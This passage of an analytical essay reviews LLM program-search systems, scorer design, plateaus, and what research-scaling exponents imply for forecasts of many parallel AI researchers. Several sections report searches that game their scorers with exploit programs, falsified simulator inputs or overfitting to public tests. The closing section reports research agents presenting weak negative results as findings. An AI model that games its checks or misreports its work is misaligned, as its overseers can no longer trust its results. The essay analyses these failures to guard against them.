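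More scoring per design can therefore be a better use of a budget than more designs. Suppose the true accuracy of designs varies with a standard deviation of one point, a single repeat adds noise of 3.9 points, and the budget covers 150 repeats:

| Designs × repeats each | Winner's measured lead over the average design | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 150 × 1 | 10.6 points | 0.66 points |
| 50 × 3 | 5.5 points | 0.92 points |
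| 15 × 10 | 2.7 points | 1.10 points |
| 5 × 30 | 1.4 points | 0.95 points |

The search that tries the most designs has the largest measured improvement but the smallest actual improvement. A curve of measured scores against the number of designs would keep rising, but much of the rise would be due to luck.

Luck matters less when the result is an object that anyone can check. An excellent packing is just as good even if the random search procedure that found it never finds it again. But that procedure may be a poor parent for later proposals. On matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve ran each program from several random starting points and scored both the best algorithm found and the share of starts that reached it, which favours procedures that succeed reliably.

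### What better scoring costs

The staged test is the remedy for noise that uses the least compute. Gideoni and colleagues combined it with a different way of choosing the winner, because averages can reward erratic designs. In their example, one design always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the rest of the time. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses nine times out of ten. They therefore estimate the probability that a single run of a design beats a single run of every rival. With both changes, independent sampling found a design that did about as well as the majority vote with ten answers. For final results, they recommend scoring at least 300 questions, compared with the 90 typically used during the search.

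To check for exploits, Oved and colleagues re-ran only the programs that would become a run's best, which took about six re-runs per run instead of 200. But an audit after the run can't recover the compute a search has already spent refining an exploit. In three of their runs every high-scoring program was an exploit, so they had to drop those runs. Recording each candidate's transaction count during the run would have made the re-runs unnecessary.

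Re-running a program also fails to catch some exploits. The false Cloudcast prices came out the same every time because the simulator calculated the price from data the program supplied. The team found them only by comparing that data with the real network.

Exact checks are the most reliable way to prevent scoring errors on mathematical problems, but they can be slow. On a problem from Fourier analysis, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast scorer with ordinary rounded arithmetic, which the search could exploit, and a slower, more reliable one with exact fractions. For polynomials whose size should stay nearly constant around a circle, they checked a limited number of points during the search and a finer set afterward. Checking more points only at the end keeps scoring fast, but the search may use all its compute on constructions that fail the finer check.

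Restricting the form of the solutions a program may submit can remove an exploit without extra compute. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they returned to their first problem, they would allow only bounded functions made of equal-width steps, which cannot vary irregularly between the points the scorer checks. For matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues rounded every number in a proposed algorithm to the nearest whole or half number before scoring it, so a nearly correct algorithm could not pass because of numerical error. Such restrictions also prevent the search from reaching solutions outside the permitted form.

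Engineering tasks need a sound scorer and test data that the search has not used. Novikov and colleagues tested their data-centre scheduling rule on recent, unseen workloads, then measured its effect across Google's machines after deployment. For a matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini, they kept half of the input shapes out of the search. When AlphaEvolve rewrote low-level code for running a language model, the scorer compared each version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input, though more processors would speed up only the random tests and not this check.

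## Where search stops improving, and what lets it improve again

Even with a sound scorer, the best score in a program search eventually stops rising. The best known solution may already be optimal, the search may be stuck below a score it could reach, or the search space may contain nothing better. A larger budget can help only if the search is stuck.

### Telling the causes apart

Only a proof can establish that a solution is optimal. In eight dimensions, 240 unit spheres can touch a central one and mathematicians have proved that 241 cannot, so a search that reaches 240 has found the optimum. In nine dimensions, the best known arrangement has 306 spheres and the best upper bound is 363, so a search that reaches 306 may still have room to improve. *AgentDiscover* (2026), a paper on agents that search with little built-in machinery, reports that PRISM, one of the engineering tasks, has a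 known optimum. That probably explains why forty EvoX runs on PRISM scored only 0.002 higher than a single run.

A search is stuck if the same setup can produce something better. The usual sign is that separate runs end at different scores. On MinMaxDist, three of ten runs found the two-ring arrangement, so the other seven had stopped too soon. A better result from a different method, with the same scorer and permitted solutions, is equally good evidence.

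If every run and every method ends at the same value, the search may have exhausted its space, the solution may be optimal, or the models may all share a blind spot. The practical test is to restate the problem so that it allows more solutions. If the score then rises at the same budget, the old formulation was probably the limit. If it doesn't, the cause is still unclear.

### What a stuck search does with its budget

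Most papers publish only the best score from a run. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues recorded every program, prompt and score from 121 runs of 100 iterations each. The runs covered four systems (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA, which has the model write down lessons from earlier attempts), five language models, six mathematical tasks and ten programming contests. In total, the runs produced 10,672 different programs.

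In the median run, about 30% of the lines added to a program exactly matched lines deleted earlier in its ancestry. Deleted lines typically returned after five iterations, and the share of returning lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Some of this growth is inevitable because deleted lines accumulate over a run. The same line can also be part of a different idea when it returns, so 30% is a rough measure of wasted work. Still, the pattern appeared with all four systems and all five models.

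The final best program was usually six edits away from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the contests. Most of the 100 iterations therefore produced programs that were not ancestors of the winner. That doesn't by itself show that a search is stuck, because if one proposal in 16 makes the next step, six steps take about 96 proposals on average.

A language model sorted every edit into nine types, and a human check of 200 edits mostly agreed with it. The most common type was tuning numerical settings, but the edits most likely to raise the score were rarer. Changes to a program's overall structure had 1.55 times the odds of an improvement, and changes that made it faster had 1.61 times. Calling a new external library had 3.58 times the odds, but there were only 104 such edits, and this was the one type on which the model and the human checker disagreed badly.

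Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how much of a run's progress came from tuning numbers in the programs. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and asked a language model, in one call, which numbers in each were worth adjusting and over what range. The median program had six such numbers. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method, then tried 24 combinations of values, 8 at random and 16 chosen based on the earlier results. The language model made no further changes.

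| Result of tuning a mid-run program | Programs |
|---|---|
| Better than the program's original score | 22 of 36 |
| No change | 8 of 36 |
| Worse | 6 of 36 |
| At least as good as the run's final best score | 13 of 15 |

The last row covers fewer programs, all from mathematical tasks. In the most extreme case, a run on a Heilbronn task ended at 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886. The run had already found a good program but not good settings for it. Tuning took one model call and 24 scorer runs, and it raised the score more than the rest of the run's budget did. Tuning can't supply a new kind of program, so it is a better substitute for the late part of a run than for the early part.

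When a run gets unstuck also depends on luck. For each of 36 breakthroughs, the team sent the original prompt to a model ten more times. The programs it returned almost always ran, but the median one scored only 76% as high as the breakthrough. A stalled run may therefore have needed only one lucky reply to improve again, which is another reason to repeat runs.

On the programming contests, a system's public score could keep rising after its performance on the hidden tests had stopped improving. When the team scored the winning programs on the hidden tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one contest, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had improved.

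A possible reason for all the tuning is that language models tend to make small changes to whatever has worked best. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) asked three large models to minimise functions they could not see, with 50 guesses per function, and compared them with CMA-ES, a standard optimiser that samples points from a bell-shaped cloud and moves the cloud towards the better ones. On made-up functions with many low points, the models won about 82 of 100 contests on average. On problems based on physical systems, where the best point was isolated, they won only 40. They had explored about 22% of the permitted range, against 71% for CMA-ES. In a separate test, the models were shown ten random points, and their next guess was always closer to the best of these than to any other, even when they were told to act as Bayesian optimisers.

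In these tests the models chose numbers rather than writing programs, so the results only suggest what happens in a program search. If the tendency carries over, exploration has to come from the surrounding system. Wang and colleagues, for example, used a larger program database. With OpenEvolve's default database size and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their search made little progress beyond about 20,000 proposals.

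### Restating the problem

On the uncertainty inequality, the search space limited further improvement. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple baselines had all stopped at 0.3521, where lower is better, because the formulation left only three numbers to choose. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote it to allow a larger class of functions and make the optimisation easier. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines then reached 0.3482 with the same budget of $20 per method. The earlier searches had improved the published value of 0.3523 by 0.0002, and the new formulation improved it by a further 0.0039, about twenty times as much. A person made that change because these systems cannot edit the formulation.

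A formulation can also be loosened gradually. The second autocorrelation inequality concerns a non-negative function f and its convolution with itself, f ∗ f. The score measures how closely f ∗ f resembles a flat-topped block, and a perfect block would score 1. Searches represent f as a step function made of equal-width bars of different heights, so adding bars lets them represent more functions. Matolcsi and Vinuesa reached 0.8892 in 2010 with 20 bars, and AlphaEvolve reached 0.8962 with 50. *An improved example for an autoconvolution inequality* (Boyer and Li, 2025) reached 0.9016 with 575 bars, using ordinary gradient methods and no language model.

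After seeing that result, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for several more hours. It adopted gradient methods on its own, added further heuristics, and reached 0.9610 with 50,000 bars. They predicted that even more bars would help. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) confirmed this by reaching 0.96258 in 15 further rounds of optimisation, after a human expert pointed out that the function needed much finer bars. The search method changed along with the number of bars, so the bars don't account for the whole gain. But if the best 20-bar function scores below 0.96, a search limited to 20 bars could not have reached 0.96 with any amount of compute.

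Agents can sometimes loosen a formulation themselves. On EinsteinArena, a public leaderboard where AI agents submit solutions to open problems, one agent doubled the resolution to 100,000 bars. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that the agents there reached 0.9626 by building on one another's solutions.

Restating a problem can help a stuck search without adding any new solutions. One of AlphaEvolve's problems was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. Georgiev and colleagues scored arrangements by the distances between cylinders rather than by the number of pairs that touch, since a count gives no credit for almost touching. The distance-based score made the search faster and more successful.

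### Hints from experts

ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing gives the best known value, suggests circles of different sizes with some at the corners and edges, and names a software library for optimising the radii. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with one that contained minimal domain knowledge. All three runs with the default prompt reached the published record, compared with one of the three with the minimal prompt.

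If the advice made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, there would still be a one in five chance that all three advised runs were among the four. The experiment alone is therefore weak evidence that the advice helps. If the success rates are close to 100% and 33%, a discovery takes about one run with the advice and three without it, so the advice saves about two runs' compute. If only one of two systems being compared had such advice in its prompt, this saving would look like an effect of the search method.

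The hint that helped AlphaEvolve so much on Nikodym sets was only that a better size was possible. When q is a perfect square, mathematicians have proved that no such set can have fewer than q² − q^(3/2) − 1 points, and the hinted search came within O(q log q) of that limit. The search without the hint had therefore plateaued because it was stuck, while the hinted search plateaued close to the true optimum. Nobody can honestly give this hint on an open problem, because nobody knows whether a better solution exists.

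Other hints supply a method. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. Its score is the square of the set's size divided by n, and lower is better. The record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers that covers everything up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat it alone, but it reached 2.6390 after Georgiev and colleagues gave it code for Singer difference sets, a known construction. The best proven lower bound is 2.434, so the hint closed about 8% of the gap between the old record and that bound. In their experience, AlphaEvolve makes the most of advice but stays close to its general idea, so a hint also narrows what the search will try.

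### Training the model during the search

In an ordinary program search, feedback changes the prompt but never the model. ThetaEvolve is one of three systems that also train the model on the results of its own proposals. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) tested the earliest of these, EvoTune, with models of 1 to 3.8 billion parameters and up to 22,400 proposals. EvoTune beat search alone at the same number of proposals on several combinatorial optimisation tasks. The paper leaves analysis of the extra compute used for training to later work.

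Wang and colleagues ran ThetaEvolve on a model of 8 billion parameters, with and without training. At 512 programs per step, 65 steps produce 33,280 programs and 100 steps produce 51,200. Both totals are below the 204,800 that Xing and colleagues give for a ThetaEvolve run, which matches a 400-step speed test on the smaller model. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Task (arrow shows the better direction) | Trained, 65 steps | Untrained, 65 steps | Untrained, 100 steps |
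|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing ↑ | 2.635984 | 2.635420 | 2.635954 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.9444 | 0.9411 | 0.9418 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.5210 | 1.5498 | 1.5491 |
| Determinant of a 29 × 29 matrix ↑ | 0.5696 | 0.5500 | 0.5515 |

As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. A trained run would therefore use up to four times as much arithmetic per program as an untrained one, so a fair comparison would be between 65 trained steps and about 260 untrained ones. On circle packing, the untrained search had nearly caught up by step 100 and might well have caught up fully by step 260. On the third autocorrelation inequality, the extra 35 steps closed less than 3% of the gap, so most of it would probably have remained even with a fourfold budget.

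Training the model did not replace building on good programs. When Wang and colleagues trained the model but always started from the original program, the results were worse than those of a search without training that built on its earlier programs. Rewarding the model only for correctly formatted answers gave no gain, so the benefit of training seems to come from the scores.

The third system is TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. They note that ordinary reinforcement learning improves the average answer, whereas a discovery needs a single excellent one. Their training objective therefore weights each answer with reward R in proportion to e^(βR). Suppose three answers have rewards of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. With β = 10, the best gets about half of the weight, and with β = 100, it gets more than 99%. Large values of β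 make early training unstable, so the system adjusts β during training. It chooses parent programs with a version of PUCT, the rule from AlphaZero, that combines the best result obtained from each program with a bonus for programs it has rarely tried.

A run has 50 steps of 512 programs, or 25,600 in total, and costs about $500 with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. To see what each component added, the team had the system write a fast GPU routine for an operation used in protein-structure prediction:

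| Setup | Fastest routine (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Neither reuse nor training (25,600 independent samples) | 5,352 |
| Training without reuse | 5,274 |
| Reuse without training | 2,061 |
| Both | 1,203 |
| Best human entry in a competition | 1,371 |

Training alone achieved almost nothing, and reuse alone cut the time by 61%. Adding training to reuse cut it by a further 42%, enough to beat the best human entry. The untrained search with reuse had stopped improving, so more samples probably would not have closed the gap. These figures come from one task and apparently one run per setup.

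On the mathematical problems, the team compared TTT-Discover with independent sampling and OpenEvolve at 25,600 samples each, but OpenEvolve's long prompts often left too little room for complete answers. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, TTT-Discover lowered the bound to 0.380876. Independent sampling reached 0.380906, which also beat AlphaEvolve's 0.380924, so more than a third of the improvement over AlphaEvolve needed no training. Beck and colleagues found no significant advantage from adding training to Hill Sampling on the same problem. The case for training is stronger on the first autocorrelation inequality, where independent sampling reached only 1.51004.

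### The record on the first autocorrelation inequality

This inequality is a useful case study because so many groups have worked on it and its score is easy to compute. If f is a step function whose n bars have heights a₀ to aₙ₋₁, *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) gives the score as

2n × (largest entry of a ∗ a) / (sum of the heights)²

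where a ∗ a is the list of heights convolved with itself. Every score is an upper bound on the constant C, so lower is better. Two bars of height 1 give a ∗ a = (1, 2, 1) and a score of 4 × 2 / 4 = 2. Heights of 2 and 1 give (4, 4, 1) and a score of 4 × 4 / 9, or about 1.78, because the peak is now spread over two positions. A smooth curve does better still, with π/2 or about 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured to be optimal. Ten well-chosen bars are enough to beat it.

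| Date | Bound | System and method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1.50992 | Matolcsi and Vinuesa, by numerical optimisation |
| May 2025 | 1.5053 | AlphaEvolve |
| Late 2025 | 1.50316 | AlphaEvolve, after a hint about a Newton-type method, with 1,319 bars |
| Late 2025 | 1.50313 | ThetaEvolve, starting from AlphaEvolve's function |
| January 2026 | 1.50286 | TTT-Discover, from scratch, with 30,000 bars, 25,600 programs and about $500 |
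| October 2026 | 1.50274 | AgentDiscover's agents |

The last result ranked first on EinsteinArena when it appeared, and other entries there may have held the record in between. Google DeepMind has not published AlphaEvolve's budgets for the bounds in the table.

The search seemed to stop improving around 1.5031. The optimisation researcher Damek Davis tried many standard methods after AlphaEvolve's result and could not improve on it. ThetaEvolve improved it by only 0.00003, mainly through small adjustments to AlphaEvolve's function. When Wang and colleagues started from scratch, they got a worse score, 1.5068. They suspected that AlphaEvolve's function was a local minimum, meaning that small changes can't improve it.

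TTT-Discover's record showed that better functions existed. According to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the search reached 1.510 with gradient methods and about 1.504 with linear programming, then improved further by concentrating on the few positions where the convolution was near its peak. Nobody suggested methods to it during the run, whereas AlphaEvolve had needed the hint. The new function also had 23 times as many bars, and the search used a different model, so the record doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training. With an 8-billion-parameter model, TTT-Discover reached 1.50525, better than ThetaEvolve's result from scratch, which used a similar model and fewer programs.

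The amount spent predicts these results poorly. AlphaEvolve beat the 2010 record of 1.50992 for a few dollars in model calls, while the three methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested got no lower than 1.519 for $20 each. With 25,600 samples each, independent sampling hadn't beaten that record, OpenEvolve had reached 1.50719, and TTT-Discover had the lowest value. More compute generally helps within one setup, but the best result it can reach depends on the setup.

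Together, all the records since 2010 have lowered the upper bound by about 0.0072, which is only 3% of the gap to the best proven lower bound, 1.28. The true constant could be just below 1.5027 or far lower, and searching for better functions can't settle which. That requires better lower bounds. One way to get them is to replace the problem with a relaxation, an easier problem whose answer provably can't exceed the true constant. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) describes two AI agents for this task, one that proposes relaxations and another that checks its proofs.

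### Problems that need a new idea

Georgiev and colleagues (2025) judged that AlphaEvolve is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight, and found that it sometimes struggles without a smooth score to optimize. They suggest that mathematicians could use its failures to label some problems "AlphaEvolve-hard". Such failures need careful interpretation, because the search on Nikodym sets, when run without hints, would have led to that label even though the construction it missed was already in the literature.

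Later records mostly support their view. The gains on the autocorrelation inequalities came from gradient methods, linear programming and finer step functions, all of which mathematicians already had. The organisers of the GPU competition similarly described TTT-Discover's routine as close in strategy to the best human entries but better executed. But systems can now find and combine more of these known techniques without help, since TTT-Discover needed no hint to pass a bound that AlphaEvolve reached with one.

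Program search can also help people reach a new idea. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced a construction from complicated high-degree surfaces. The mathematicians replaced these with simpler surfaces, added a probabilistic argument, and obtained a construction better than both AlphaEvolve's and the best one in the literature. The 2025 judgement also covers only searches that score constructions, not AI systems that write proofs directly.

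## What the evidence implies for projections of many parallel AI researchers

Some forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that data centres will soon run thousands or millions of AI researchers at once, and that their numbers will let them make discoveries faster than human scientists. Program search can test part of that assumption, because it is one of the few forms of automated research in which people have varied the amount of parallel work and measured the result.

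### The argument

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which the hardware that trained a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or together on one. He expected real-world data and social factors to keep progress from being instant and to slow some fields more than others. Fortune (2026) reports that he restated the idea in January 2026 and expected clusters able to run millions of instances by about 2027.

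The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* similarly forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading AI lab will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, considers an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. It estimates a 60% chance that better software alone would then compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the same year, projects faster progress. By Forethought's account, the scenario's forecasters expect software progress to speed up fivefold once AI matches the best human programmers,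 and 417-fold once it matches the best human researchers.

Projections of many parallel AI researchers assume that companies can copy AI researchers cheaply, that more copies produce more research, and that this research includes results people have not reached. The first assumption is the safest, although running each copy costs money. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved one open mathematical problem in 15 hours for $218 and another in 16 hours for $247, or about $15 an hour. At that price, running a million copies all year would cost about $130 billion.

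### Researchers to the power λ

Economists describe research with a formula that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Leaving out a constant, it reads:

new technology per year = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology they have reached. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to more researchers working at the same time, and β measures how much harder improvements become as technology advances.

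If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress, but λ falls below 1 when their work overlaps. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) contrasts research with ordinary production, where a second factory doubles the supply of goods. A second team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing, because anyone can use an idea once it exists.

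The table shows how much faster than a single researcher a group would make progress at the same level of technology:

| λ | 1,000 researchers | 1,000,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.8 | 250 times | 63,000 times |
| 0.6 | 63 times | 4,000 times |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.3 | 8 times | 63 times |

At λ = 0.5, a million copies do the work of 1,000 researchers whose efforts never overlap. The efforts of a real team of 1,000 do overlap, so the team does the work of only about 32 such researchers. A company that replaced this team with a million equally capable copies would therefore speed up its research about 32-fold with 1,000 times the staff.

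The other exponent slows the larger team's progress over time. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors needed ever more research effort. A sudden increase in copies could therefore speed up progress only temporarily, unless that progress leads to more or better researchers.

Thinking faster speeds up research more than adding copies does, because copies duplicate some of each other's work. In Forethought's model, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace of software progress by 5.5, while having 30 times as many copies multiplies it by 2.8. Both gains are far below 30 because the model also assumes that researchers need compute for experiments and that compute stays fixed. Combining the two changes gives a speed-up of 15, compared with about 8 for 900 times as many copies at human speed.

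### Estimates of λ for AI research

Forethought sets λ at 0.6 and attributes half of software progress to thinking and half to experiments. In its model, the pace of progress therefore grows with the number of copies to the power 0.3 (range 0.15 to 0.6). It describes its results as significantly influenced by guesswork. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the same kind of formula but assume only that λ is at most 1. They tried to estimate how well extra labour can replace compute for experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues call their findings inconclusive.

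The *AI 2027* forecasters asked AI researchers how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow them down, and the typical answer was 40%. If ten times as many researchers shared the same compute, each would work at 60% of the old pace, and the group would make six times as much progress. Progress would then scale with the number of researchers to the power of about 0.78, without accounting for duplicated work. This estimate relies on the opinions of a few people, most of whom have probably never experienced such a cut.

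Historical data can't easily determine λ and β separately. During steady growth, the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort equals λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both technology and research effort about triple each year for AI, so the ratio is about 1. But exponents of 0.6 and exponents of 0.3 fit that record equally well. If the number of researchers suddenly rose a thousandfold, progress would speed up 63-fold if both exponents were 0.6, but only 8-fold if both were 0.3.

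Economists need the ratio more than λ itself to decide whether progress would keep accelerating. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that better AI could produce enough additional AI research to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that automates all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and finds that growth becomes explosive within six years.

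Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or compute if each extra point of AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, raised research effort by at least 15%. In an Anthropic survey, engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, this is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high, but they expect the return per point to be rising. In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, two of them called the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the model and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

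Trammell objects that these models treat λ as constant however many researchers there are. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because people have to find, build and test the improvements over several rounds. He proposes that the tools for dividing and coordinating work limit how many researchers a project can use at once. The usual forecasts hold if those tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer or may not happen. The limit might start much higher for AI researchers than for people, because copies share the same knowledge and can read one another's code and logs without training.

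### What program search shows about λ

In program search, the number of proposals per round corresponds to the number of researchers, and the number of rounds needed to reach a target corresponds to time. λ is then the exponent that relates an increase in proposals per round to the speedup. Two of the experiments on packing 26 circles give enough data to calculate λ.

Going from three to seven programs per call let TurboEvolve reach a score of 2.635 about 1.5 times as fast, which gives λ ≈ 0.49. The formula that Xing and colleagues fitted to their searches gives about 0.82, its exponent for breadth divided by its exponent for depth. The two values come from different models and different stages of the search. TurboEvolve was close to the record, while the formula describes much poorer packings. AlphaEvolve's thread experiment also implies a λ below 1 but gives no figure.

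All of these experiments used small numbers of parallel workers, which matters because λ can change with breadth. The earlier example of three improvements in sequence, each with a 1 in 100 chance per proposal, shows how:

| Increase in proposals per round | Speed-up | λ over this range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 9.6 times | 0.98 |
| 10 to 100 | 6.6 times | 0.82 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1.6 times | 0.20 |
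| 1,000 to 10,000 | none | 0.00 |

Testing this search with 1 and 100 proposals per round would give λ = 0.90, which implies a speed-up of about 4,000-fold at 10,000 proposals per round. The actual speed-up is 100-fold. An accurate measurement of λ at small scale can therefore give a very poor forecast for a million copies.

By the same arithmetic, nearly all of a million copies are wasted if the next step succeeds once in a hundred tries, but most are useful if it succeeds once in a million. Large populations therefore suit problems where a successful next step is very rare but can be checked, such as the hardest open problems that program search has worked on. Even then, each step has to wait for the one before it.

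Copies can also work on different problems, as Amodei suggests. A thousand copies working on a thousand unrelated problems don't duplicate one another's work, so the group's λ stays close to 1 until worthwhile problems run short. Program search has already begun to reach that limit, because many of the known constructions that it matched but couldn't improve are probably optimal.

### Where the comparison fails

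A scorer can grade a circle packing in seconds, so a search can easily pick the best of 10,000 proposals. Picking the best of 10,000 research papers is harder. If an expert needed two days to judge each one, a group of 1,000 experts would need 20 working days for all 10,000 papers and about eight years for a million. AI reviewers could take over the work, but they might accept some bad papers. In fields where results take this long to check, the measured exponents probably overstate what extra AI researchers can do, because the experiments leave out most of the checking work that such fields require.

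Exponents from program search can also underestimate how research scales, because most searches generate all their parallel proposals for the same next step, whereas a research team divides a project into different tasks. A group of AI researchers that divides its work well might have a higher λ than any program search, so these exponents are neither upper nor lower limits for research in general.

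The compute figures also omit human work, such as framing the problem. On the uncertainty inequality, running more copies of the same search would have stopped at the same value until researchers rewrote the problem.

Cunningham and colleagues build a similar distinction into their model. They think it plausible that AI will first speed up work whose results are easy to verify, such as optimising code or solving certain mathematical problems, while other research lags behind. Fast improvement in one part may then do little for the whole. In one of their examples, a system needs two processes that initially use equal amounts of compute. If AI cuts the compute one of them needs by a factor of a thousand, the whole system becomes only about twice as efficient, and further progress depends on the other process.

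### Open problems with an exact check

Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, tested AI systems on problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Bloom runs a website that lists these problems, 652 of which were open in August 2026. He chose 68 conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. To solve one, an AI system must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The check is exact, as in circle packing, but it doesn't measure partial progress.

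Each of five models made one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none in 272 combined attempts.

The team then ran more attempts with GPT-6 Astra. Together with the benchmark run, they gave these results:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
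| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Conjecture 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Erdős believed that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved this. Such results support the assumption that AI can solve problems that people have not, at least when the problem is precisely stated.

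All attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, so about 11 times the spending produced 2.5 times as many solutions. The additional attempts had larger budgets and different agent setups, and some conjectures received more attempts than others, so this ratio doesn't measure λ or cleanly show how solutions scale with spending. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that the additional results are not a benchmark score and suggests that future work measure scaling more systematically.

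A pricing problem made a somewhat fairer comparison possible. GPT-6 Astra had no published price at the time, so the team metered its spending at the lower price of GPT-5.6 Sol. As a result, unsuccessful attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. With the same setup and one attempt per conjecture, the model also solved conjecture 1 for $405, so raising the limit from $300 to about $550 increased the number of solutions from two to three. One extra solution is weak evidence, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that the model might have paced itself differently if it had been told its true budget.

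Every attempt at Conjectures 74 and 126 succeeded, so additional copies would only have saved time. Conjectures 548 and 571 were each solved in one of three attempts, and if that is their true rate, ten copies would have about a 98% chance of solving each one. The 56 unsolved conjectures had about three failed attempts each, which is too few to tell difficult problems from impossible ones. If a problem had a one in five chance of being solved per attempt, three attempts in a row would still fail about half the time.

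The copies also sometimes solved a problem in the same way. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three different arguments among the six disproofs of conjecture 74 and three among the four proofs of conjecture 126. The two disproofs of conjecture 1 were essentially the same.

Other groups soon solved many more of the 68. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the solutions, counted 17 by 29 October. Many of them came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The earlier failures therefore poorly predicted what AI could soon solve. Epoch does not report the compute used for these solutions, so the increase could come from a stronger model, more attempts or both.

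### Open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on tasks with no exact scorer. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional GPU credits and web access. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

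The agents did all the engineering without human help, but human experts rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that.

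Both runs ended with more than half of the money for model calls unspent. The agents stopped because they misjudged their work and the time they had left, so a larger budget would have made little difference.

Three failures in three runs, including a repeat on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, are by themselves weak evidence of what a thousand copies would do. If a single run had a 60% chance of success, three independent runs would all fail about 6% of the time. The logs are stronger evidence, because the repeat reproduced nearly all of the same faults. If copies share a weakness in judgement, their failures are correlated, and running more of them helps less than it would if their failures were independent. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They released the material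 for the paper that is now public so that other experts can judge it.

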